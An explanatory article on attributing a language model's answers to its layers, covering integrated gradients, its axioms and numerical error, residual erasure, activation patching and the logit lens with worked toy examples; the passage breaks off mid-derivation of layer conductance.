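# Integrated gradients and residual erasure: attributing a language model's answers to its layers

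## What it means to attribute an answer to a layer

Integrated gradients and residual erasure are methods for finding which layers of a language model an answer depends on. Integrated gradients adds up the output's gradient along a path from an uninformative internal state to the real one. Residual erasure overwrites the internal state of one token at one layer and measures how much the answer changes. Both require access to the model's internal values, so outside researchers mostly apply them to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

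A language model is a stack of layers that share a design but have different learned weights. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the model with 1.5 billion parameters has 28 layers and the one with 32 billion has 64; GPT-3 had 96. A standard model runs every layer for every token, however easy or difficult the text is, so it is natural to ask which layers an answer comes from and whether the upper ones contribute much to it. But "which layer produced the answer?" can mean at least three things, and a good measurement of one can be a bad measurement of another.

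### Tokens, positions and predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it:

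$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = P(t_1) \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

The network keeps a separate vector for each token position at every layer. It predicts the token at position *i* + 1 from the vector at position *i*. If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the answer is "Paris", the network computes the probability of "Paris" from the vector at the position of "is". This shift by one is easy to overlook when reading attribution maps, which have positions on one axis and layers on the other.

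A single run of the model is enough to get the probability of every token in a longer answer. One can feed in the prompt together with the recorded answer and look up, at each position, the probability of the token that came next. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on how data flows through applications built on language models, uses this procedure. With a prompt of *P* tokens and an answer of *n* tokens, the model predicts the answer tokens at positions *P* to *P* + *n* − 1. An attribution has to explain the probabilities of these answer tokens.

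### What one layer does

Most current language models are transformers of the "pre-norm" kind, in which normalisation comes before each computation. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, write one such layer as four steps:

$$a_l = \text{SelfAttention}_l(\text{RMSNorm}(h_l))$$

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{RMSNorm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

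$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ holds the vectors of all positions as they enter layer *l*. RMSNorm rescales each vector to a standard size. The attention block computes an output $a_l$ from the rescaled vectors, and the layer adds $a_l$ to $h_l$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then computes $m_l$ from the rescaled sum, and the layer adds that as well, so $h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$.

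With layers counted from 1, $h_1$ is the embedding, the vector that the model stores for each vocabulary token. (Hu and colleagues count from 0, which only shifts every index by one.) After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises $h_{L+1}$ once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

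Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Two terms follow from this picture. The value of the stream at one position after layer *l* is the state at layer *l*. What layer *l* itself adds, $a_l + m_l$, is its layer contribution. The final state is the embedding plus all the contributions:

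$$h_{L+1} = h_1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

If we ignore the final normalisation, each logit splits into one term per attention head (attention runs as several heads in parallel) and one per MLP. Ferrando and colleagues show how to compute these terms. But each term measures only the direct effect of a head or MLP on the output. That head or MLP also changes the input to every later layer, and those indirect effects are counted in the later layers' terms.

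Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions, and *Sightline* bases its theory on this fact. The output of an attention head at position *i* is a weighted sum over positions *j* ≤ *i*, with weights that the head computes from the vectors themselves. Normalisation and MLPs handle each position separately.

In the example, "France" can raise the probability of "Paris" only if attention at a later position reads from the position of "France" at some layer. After the last layer there is no more attention, so the state at "France" can affect only the prediction of the word right after it. Any measure of how strongly the answer "Paris" depends on that state must therefore reach zero after the last layer in every model. The architecture doesn't determine how early the dependence drops, so that is worth measuring.

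These equations describe the Qwen 2.5 models that Hu and colleagues study, but not every model. Some hybrids replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) still describe pre-norm as the predominant design, but they name Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 as frontier models adopting redesigned residual connections in place of plain addition. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the residual stream has several vectors at each position, and a constrained matrix mixes them from one layer to the next. A method that overwrites or integrates over a single vector at each position would need adapting for such a model.

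### State and contribution

Measuring a model's states can easily lead to wrong conclusions about what its layers contribute. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measures how similar the states at different layers are over 10,000 text passages. It summarizes the result as a score that would be 1 if the states were all alike and would equal the number of layers if they were unrelated. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the score is between 1.15 and 2.30.

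Gahtan and colleagues warn against taking a low score as evidence that depth goes unused. Their paper proves that in an idealised stack, where all contributions have the same statistical spread and none is correlated with any other, the score is 2*L*/(*L* + 1). This stays below 2 at any depth and is about 1.94 for 32 layers. The score is low because each state includes the contributions of all earlier layers, so the state after layer 21 shares 20 of its 21 layer contributions with the state after layer 20. Most of the measured models score below even the idealised value, which Gahtan and colleagues attribute largely to correlated contributions.

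Contributions have a complication of their own, since what a layer adds depends on what earlier layers added. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, make this exact. Let $g_i(h)$ be what layer *i* adds when its input is *h*, and let *j* be a later layer. They split the contribution of layer *j* as follows:

$$g_j(h + g_i(h)) = g_j(h) + \delta_{ij}(h)$$

The term $g_j(h)$ is what layer *j* would have added without layer *i*, and $\delta_{ij}(h)$ is the change that layer *i* caused in that contribution. If $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, layer *j* adds the same thing with or without layer *i*. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the length of $\delta_{ij}$ for neighbouring layers averaged 0.54 times the length of the later layer's whole contribution, up from 0.30 before training. This ratio can exceed 1, because the two parts can point in partly opposite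 directions, so it isn't a share. Some of what a layer adds is therefore due to a pair or a larger group of layers, and there is no neutral rule for dividing the credit among them.

### Three readings of the question

Someone who asks which layer produced "Paris" may want to know up to what depth the answer still needs the state at "France". To test this, one can replace the state at one position and one layer, then run the layers above on the result. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, did so with short family stories that end in a relation for the model to fill in, such as "daughter" or "uncle". They changed one relation word in the story, which changed the model's answer. Then they restored the original state at that word, at a single layer, and checked whether the original answer returned. This method, called activation patching, replaces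 a state with one from a run on a different, chosen prompt. At depths where restoring the state brings back the original answer, later positions have not yet picked up the word's meaning or still get it directly from that position. Once restoring it no longer works, the information has already moved to later positions. Residual erasure addresses the same question but uses an average state as the replacement.

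Or they may want to know how much layer 20's own contribution matters. The usual test is layer skipping, which removes $a_{20} + m_{20}$, keeps everything accumulated before it, and lets the rest of the network run. The result can be very different from that of testing the state at "France". Attention might collect everything useful from that position by layer 15, after which its state no longer matters, while layers 16 to 30 do much of the processing of the collected material at the position of "is". Conversely, a token's state may remain necessary up to layer 25 simply because attention had not collected its information earlier, even if the layers in between barely changed it. Integrated gradients can be applied to either a state or a layer's contribution, so readers need to know which was used to interpret the resulting map.

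Finally, someone attributing an answer to a layer may want to know from which layer onward an observer could read the answer. The standard tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the state at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict there. Curth and colleagues point out that this amounts to treating the contributions of all remaining layers as zero.

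In the family stories used by Curth and colleagues, relation words became readable around two thirds of the way up in all the models they tested. On stories that chain ten relations, however, Phi-4-Reasoning had the right word on top up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers and only 10% of the time at the final one, where its top token was often a blank line to fill in. They suspect that this is partly an artefact of prompting the model without the format used in its later training. Either way, the late layers changed the output a great deal after the answer had become readable. The lens can also miss an answer, since a state may contain it in a form that the output step doesn't pick up.

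The pairing of integrated gradients with residual erasure comes from research on how models use their depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (May 2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts asked whether deep models use their additional layers for computations that shallow models cannot perform, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. They applied the two methods, along with layer skipping and other measures, to the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. In December 2025, Hu and colleagues applied much of the same toolkit to Qwen 2.5 models and asked whether model size, training for long written-out reasoning, or harder problems would change the findings. Both groups concluded that models underuse their depth, but that conclusion depends on which of the three readings the measurements address.

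### A network small enough to check by hand

We can calculate each method's attributions exactly in a toy network. The network has two positions, A followed by B, and each holds a single number instead of a vector. A starts at 3 and B at 0. Layer 1 has only attention, which copies A's value into B. Layer 2 has only an MLP, which squares B. The output is B's final value. The network has no normalisation or softmax.

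| | State at A | State at B | Layer contribution at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3 | 0 | none |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The last column follows from the rule that layers only add. Layer 1 adds A's value to B, which has the same effect as copying it because B starts at 0. To square a number *b*, layer 2 has to add *b*² − *b*, which is 6 when *b* = 3. The output is (A + B)² as a function of the starting values of A and B.

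A real MLP applies the same function at every position, so it would square A as well as B. Leaving A at 3 in the toy doesn't affect the result, because nothing takes A as input after layer 1. The toy still preserves the dependence between layers that Kim and Lim isolate, since layer 2 would add nothing if B held 0 instead of 3. The output step reports the number at B, so the logit lens gives 0 at the embedding, 3 after layer 1 and 9 after layer 2.

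## Integrated gradients: definition and guarantees

The obvious measure of how strongly an output depends on some number in a network is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every input at once. But the gradient only describes how the output behaves very close to the actual input, where the output is often flat.

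Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients (IG), illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

$$F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, so the output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger *x*. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at the reference state *x* = 0 and *x* is the only input that could account for the rise. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives zero.

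A language model's token probabilities flatten out in a similar way when the model is confident. Because of the softmax, the gradient of a token's probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. The gradients of the probability of "Paris" therefore tend to shrink as that probability approaches 1.

IG averages the gradient along the path from the reference state to the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives 1, the full rise.

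### The formula and why the attributions add up

Let *F* be a function with a single number as its output, such as the probability of an answer token. Let *x* be the actual input, with components $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and let *x*′ be the reference state. The straight path between them is $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with α running from 0 to 1. The attribution to component *i* is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

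The attribution to component *i* is the change in that component times its average gradient along the path. When *x* is an internal state, *F* is the part of the network above it.

Completeness, the property that the attributions sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), follows in two steps. Write $g(\alpha) = F(\gamma(\alpha))$ for the output along the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i} (x_i - x'_i)$$

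Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The argument works only if *F* is smooth enough. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this condition is too weak. Cantor's staircase function is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, but it climbs from 0 to 1, so integrating its gradient gives 0 where completeness requires 1. Kinks can also lie along the path. The function max($x_1$, $x_2$) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined along that path.

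The corrected theorem of Lerma and Lucas requires *F* to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness has a fixed upper limit, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. For most networks, these conditions are a technicality. Many current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and these are differentiable everywhere.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by properties that they think attributions ought to have, which they call axioms.

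| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If *x* and *x*′ differ in exactly one input and *F*(*x*) ≠ *F*(*x*′), that input gets a nonzero attribution |
| Dummy | If *F* does not depend on an input at all, that input gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) |
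| Linearity | The attributions for *aF* + *bG* are *a* times those for *F* plus *b* times those for *G* |
| Symmetry | If swapping inputs *i* and *j* never changes *F*, and the two have equal values in *x* and equal values in *x*′, they get equal attributions |

The original paper treats the first two as parts (a) and (b) of sensitivity.

IG satisfies all six properties. It depends on the network only through the gradients of *F*, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradients are linear in *F*, and the gradient for an input that *F* ignores is zero everywhere. Two inputs that start equal and end equal stay equal along a straight path, so a function that is symmetric in them has equal gradients for both at every point on the path.

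Sensitivity follows from completeness together with the factor $x_i - x'_i$. This factor makes the attribution zero for any input at its reference value, so when only one input differs, that input receives the entire change in output. Completeness alone does not guarantee sensitivity, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. A method could assign the whole change to an input that stayed at its reference value, and the attributions would still add up to the correct total.

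Implementation invariance excludes some well-known methods. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

The network *f* subtracts 1 after applying the inner ReLU to $x_1$, and *g* subtracts it before, but their outputs agree for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which use finite differences instead of gradients as they work back through the layers, give different attributions for *f* and *g*.

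The invariance holds for the function IG is explaining. For a state in the middle of a language model, that function is only the part of the network above that state, so two models that give identical answers can still have different layer attributions.

The log-probability of a multi-token answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so by linearity the attributions for the tokens add up to the attribution for the whole answer.

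### A worked product, and the error from taking steps

Take $F = x_1 x_2$ at (3, 2), with (0, 0) as the reference state. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals 2α along the path, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which equals 3α:

$$\text{IG}_1 = 3 \int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3 \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 2 \int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3$$

The two add up to 6, the output. Multiplying gradient by input at the endpoint would give 6 to each, or 12 in total.

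With (0, 0) as the reference state, the split would be even for any values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, for a product of powers of the inputs, each measured from the reference state, IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, the first input gets 100/101 of the output. The split also depends on the reference state. For $x_1 x_2$, starting from (3, 0) instead of (0, 0), IG gives 0 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$.

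For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software averages the gradient over *m* points on the path. The formula of Sundararajan and colleagues places each point at the far end of its step:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

With four steps, the product example comes out as follows.

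| Points | Values of α | Attribution to each input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Left endpoints | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Midpoints | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 3 | 6 |

Using right endpoints overestimates the attributions because the gradient grows along the path, so each step uses the highest gradient in its interval. With *m* steps, each attribution is 3(1 + 1/*m*), which is still 3.15 at 20 steps and 3.01 at 300.

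*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on this kind of error for left endpoints. The bound is the sum, over all steps, of half the integrand's slope times the square of the step's width. In the example, the integrand 6α has slope 6, so four steps of width 0.25 give a bound of 0.75, which is exactly the shortfall in the table. The paper's algorithm places the points to minimize the bound.

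Midpoints are exact here only because the gradient changes linearly, so a single midpoint would have been enough. More generally, Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses *m* suitably placed and weighted points to integrate any polynomial up to degree 2*m* − 1 exactly. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a graph neural network out of polynomial operations so that this rule would apply. For their four-block version, eight points reduced the error in the sum to rounding error. The guarantee does not hold for networks with ReLU or softmax, so for a language model one has to find an adequate number of steps by trial.

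### Completeness as a check on the steps

Completeness makes it easy to check whether the approximation uses enough steps. The attributions should add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), which takes two runs of the model to compute. In the example, four right-endpoint steps give a total of 7.5 instead of 6, so more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

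The number of steps used in practice still varies widely, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass. *LIG* (2026), which applies IG within the layers of the language model BERT, typically uses 32 right-endpoint steps. *XU-RS* (2026) computed attributions for a language model's prompt embeddings against 128 reference states, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five.

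*SwiftLoop* (2026) applies integrated gradients with only two to four midpoints to a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly. Rank correlations with the four-point attributions were between 0.71 and 0.99. This is somewhat reassuring because the method mainly needs a ranking, but four points are themselves a coarse standard.

A correct sum is necessary for accurate attributions, but it doesn't guarantee them, because errors can cancel. Take $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at (1, 1), again with (0, 0) as the baseline. The exact attributions are 1 and −1. Four right-endpoint steps give 1.25 and −1.25, each off by 25%, but their sum is exactly right. Feng and colleagues prove that, in general, the completeness gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral, which can be small even when the errors of the separate terms are large. When individual attributions matter, it also helps to double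 the number of steps and check whether the attributions change.

The check is uninformative for some estimators because they pass it by construction. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, credits each step with the actual change in output across it instead of using the gradient, so the changes add up to the total whether there are four steps or 64. With the ordinary sum of gradients, Nguyen found a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*.

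### Is the straight path the only choice?

Completeness holds on other paths too, since the total change depends only on the endpoints. But the split between inputs depends on the path. In the product example, a path that first moves $x_1$ from 0 to 3 and then $x_2$ from 0 to 2 gives 0 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$. Moving $x_2$ first swaps these attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call all such methods path methods. They argue for the straight line on the grounds that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

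Neither claim holds as stated. The paper based the first on Eric Friedman's theorem about sharing the cost of a project among participants, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not transfer to neural networks. In cost sharing, the cost starts at zero and never falls when a participant demands more, and nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as an input grows, and attributions can be negative.

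Paths that double back disprove the claim. In the product example, one such path starts at (0, 0), goes once anticlockwise around the rectangle with opposite corners (0, 0) and (3, 2), then follows the bottom edge and goes up to (3, 2). Integrating along this path satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives −6 to $x_1$ and 12 to $x_2$, even though increasing either input never lowers the product on the rectangle. The paths in Friedman's theorem are monotone, meaning that no input reverses direction, and no average over such paths could give a negative attribution here. As of 2022, it was not known whether the claim would hold if it also allowed averages over paths that double back.

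Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes this. It requires that no attribution be negative if *F* never decreases along any monotone path from the reference state to the input. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, the methods satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths. They extend the result to networks with ReLU under some conditions.

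Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim. Symmetry constrains only inputs with equal values and equal reference values, so a method can satisfy it by using the straight path in those cases and a curved one everywhere else. They concede that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to the straight line. But the gap affects even simple cases such as the product at (3, 2), where symmetry does not force the even split because 3 and 2 differ.

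Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when someone changes the units of an input, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the network to match. If $x_1$ is measured in units of 3 and $x_2$ in units of 2, the product becomes $6 u_1 u_2$ at (1, 1). The two inputs are now equal, so symmetry applies and each gets 3. Their paper gives four characterisations of IG.

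| Methods under consideration | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Any method with one reference state | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| Any method with one reference state | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| Any method with one reference state, for analytic (very smooth) functions | The division by exponents for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

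Proportionality concerns functions that depend only on the sum of the inputs, with zero as the reference state. Each input's attribution must then be proportional to its value. Symmetric monotonicity compares gradients: if the gradient of *F* for input *i* is nowhere larger than the gradient of *G* for input *j*, then *i* may not get more per unit of distance travelled than *j* does. (Inputs that have not moved get zero, and networks with kinks need a slightly adjusted version.)

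Every characterisation in the table assumes a method that compares one input with one given reference state, but only the first assumes a path. The other three derive the straight line. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that classifies attribution methods by their assumptions, concludes that each characterisation "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". This is right about the class but wrong about the path in the last three, which are therefore stronger than the survey allows.

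This requires more specific axioms. The rule for products of powers is just the attribution IG gives for those functions, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from the division of the change along it. They prove that once the path is fixed, the line integral is the only way to divide the change that satisfies a set of axioms much like those above. They then choose the path by optimal transport, which looks for the most efficient way to turn a distribution of reference states into the distribution of real data. In the ideal case each path is again a straight line, starting from a reference state matched to the input, so the main choice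 left to debate is the reference state.

### Attribution and removal

None of these axioms covers how changing part of the network affects the output. Sensitivity comes closest, but it applies only when a single input differs from the reference state, and it requires only that the input's attribution be nonzero. In the product example, each input gets an attribution of 3, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 6.

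The difference can be more extreme. Take min($x_1$, $x_2$) at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference state, an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose. Because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight path, IG attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. But setting $x_2$ to zero reduces the output to zero. The dummy axiom guarantees zero attribution for inputs that have no effect, but it doesn't rule out zero attribution for inputs that are indispensable. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over all orders of switching the inputs from their reference values to their actual values, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

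"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports finding no empirical test that could distinguish a poor attribution method from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the altered data, and uses axioms instead. For example, if the score drops when someone alters the most highly rated pixels of an image, the cause may be that the network never saw such an image in training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether IG's attributions predict the effect of changing a network's internal states.

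## Integrated gradients inside the network

IG works on the state at a middle layer just as it does on the input, with the part of the network above that layer as the function to explain.

Let $z_l$ be the states of all positions after layer *l*, so that $z_0$ is the embedding and $z_L$ the final state. (In the layer equations given earlier, this is $h_{l+1}$.) Let $G_l(u)$ be the output that results from overwriting $z_l$ with *u* and running layers *l* + 1 to *L*. With a reference state $z'_l$, component *j* of the state at position *t* gets the attribution

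$$\text{IG}^{(l)}_{t,j} = (z_l - z'_l)_{t,j} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G_l\left(z'_l + \alpha (z_l - z'_l)\right)}{\partial u_{t,j}} \, d\alpha$$

A state can have thousands of components, but a map needs one number for each position, and the natural choice is their sum, $s_l[t] = \sum_j \text{IG}^{(l)}_{t,j}$. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compute these scores at every layer of text classifiers such as BERT, then combine them with gradients of the attention weights. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, apply the same formula to models that fill in masked tokens over many steps instead of generating text from left to right.

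All positions move together from the reference to their actual states, so the scores at one layer are shares of a common total. If only the state at "France" moved and the rest stayed at their actual values, then by completeness its score would equal the whole change in output. Two runs of the model would give the same number without gradients.

### Every layer divides up the same output

Completeness, applied to $G_l$, gives that total:

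$$\sum_t s_l[t] = G_l(z_l) - G_l(z'_l) = F(x) - G_l(z'_l)$$

The second step holds because running the upper layers on the state they normally receive for $x$ reproduces the model's ordinary output, $F(x)$. The choice of layer therefore affects the total only through the reference state. If all the reference states come from running one reference prompt $x'$ through the network, the total is $F(x) - F(x')$ at every layer.

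Aswal and Hudelot get their reference states by masking the prompt and running the model. At each of the six denoising steps they checked, the change in output was identical for all 12 layers tested. The scores matched that change to within 0.8% with 1,000 points on the path, but the analyses used only 12 points.

So the scores divide a given amount of credit among the positions at one layer, and they cannot rank the layers. Suppose "France" scores 0.6 at layer 5 and 0.1 at layer 20, with matching references. This means that 0.5 of the credit moved to other positions between those layers, not that layer 5 matters six times as much as layer 20.

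The toy network shows this clearly. With zero as the reference for both positions at every depth, the scores are as follows.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

At the embedding, the output is (A + B)². A moves from 0 to 3 while B stays at 0, so the gradient for A is 6α, which averages 3, and A's score is 3 × 3 = 9. After layer 1, the output is B², and the same calculation gives B all 9 units. After layer 2, the output is B itself, which moves from 0 to 9 with a gradient of 1, so B's score is again 9.

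The credit moves from A to B at layer 1, where attention copies the value. Layer 2 turns a 3 into a 9, but the map doesn't show this. Signed IG scores change when credit moves between positions, but not when a layer processes information within one position. If an MLP at the position of "is" did all the difficult processing, the scores before and after it could be identical.

The totals can differ between layers when each layer's reference state is chosen separately. Suppose we use A = 1, B = 0 as the reference at every depth in the toy network. At the embedding, this state leads to an output of 1, so the scores add up to 8. After layer 1, the same state leads to an output of 0, so the scores add up to 9. The extra unit comes only from reusing the same numbers at a different depth. Running the reference forward would turn it into A = 1, B = 1 after layer 1, and the scores would add up to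 8 at every depth.

A zero state avoids this problem in networks without bias terms, because it stays zero through all later layers. Mean states, the usual choice for residual erasure, are not guaranteed to avoid it.

### Absolute values, norms and missing positions

Many attribution maps show absolute values or vector lengths instead of signed scores, and these unsigned values don't have to add up to the same total at every layer. For example, if B starts at −1 instead of 0 in the toy network, again with a zero reference, the output is (3 − 1)² = 4. At the embedding, A gets 6 and B gets −2. After layer 1, A gets 0 and B gets 4. The signed total is 4 both times, but the absolute values add up to 8 at the embedding and 4 after layer 1.

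Layer 1 merges a positive and a negative effect into one number, so half the importance would seem to vanish there on a map of absolute values. If the map includes all positions, though, its values can't all shrink to zero, because they always add up to at least the size of the signed total.

The length of the attribution vector at a position has no such floor. If 100 components each have an attribution of 0.01, they add up to 1, but the vector's length is 0.1. A map of lengths can therefore fade because the attribution is spread over more components. The length also depends on which coordinate axes describe the state, while the signed sum does not, because it is the dot product of the state's displacement and the average gradient.

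Leaving out positions also breaks the equality. Aswal and Hudelot define a measure called attribution depth, which averages the layer numbers and weights each layer by the absolute scores of the prompt tokens:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l l \, M_l}{\sum_l M_l}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} |s_l[t]|$$

They average this over the denoising steps. Their 24-layer model had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it answered "Yes" far too often. They wanted to know whether "Yes" answers drew on the prompt at a different depth from "No" answers. For both answers, the use of the prompt was centred just above layer 7.

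This is reasonable evidence against a difference in depth between the two answers, because any distortion in the measure probably affects both similarly. It doesn't show that the model works out its answer around layer 7, because a layer's weight falls when attention moves credit from the prompt to the positions being filled in, or when positive and negative scores merge.

Another experiment in the same paper makes better use of the scores. The model had to follow a chain of facts to one of two possible answers, with irrelevant facts mixed in. By linearity, subtracting a token's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one gives its attribution for the difference. Aswal and Hudelot calculated what share of the positive attributions fell on the correct chain. This share was well above chance and rose towards later layers. It was almost the same for the 286 questions that the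 model answered acceptably and the 69 for which it chose the wrong option. Aswal and Hudelot treat such results as hypotheses to confirm with interventions.

### Gradient times activation

A cheaper method skips the integral and multiplies each component of the actual state by its gradient there:

$$\sum_j (z_l)_{t,j} \, \frac{\partial G_l(z_l)}{\partial u_{t,j}}$$

This measures how fast the output would fall if the state at position *t* shrank by a tiny fraction. It is often a poor estimate of what would happen if the state shrank all the way to zero.

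In the toy network, gradient times activation adds up to 18 at the embedding, 18 after layer 1 and 9 after layer 2. The first two totals are twice the output because the layers above still include a squaring step. The total drops at layer 2 because that layer computes the square, so the drop does not show whether the model still depends on the state.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out that the method can credit a unit with far more than the output. Suppose a network computes max(*y* − 1, 0) from a hidden value *y* = 1.1. The output is 0.1, but gradient times activation gives 1.1. (Their own example puts *y* just below 1, where the gradient is actually zero, but the argument works just above it.)

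A model with RMSNorm rescales the final state before computing the logits, so changing that state's length has essentially no effect on the output. Gradient times activation therefore sums to almost exactly zero after the last layer, even at the positions the answer is read from.

IG with a zero reference has a related problem. The output jumps very near the start of the path from zero to the final state and then stays constant. Fifty evenly spaced points will usually miss the jump, so the scores will add up to roughly zero instead of the full change. The completeness check would catch this error.

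### Layer conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed conductance as a way to measure how much of an input's attribution flows through a hidden unit. They start with ordinary IG on the inputs and use the chain rule to split each gradient by the hidden units it passes through. For a hidden unit *y*, the total over all inputs is

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

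Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this simplifies. As the input moves along its straight path, *y* changes at the rate $dy/d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \, \partial y / \partial x_i$. Moving the sum inside the integral gives

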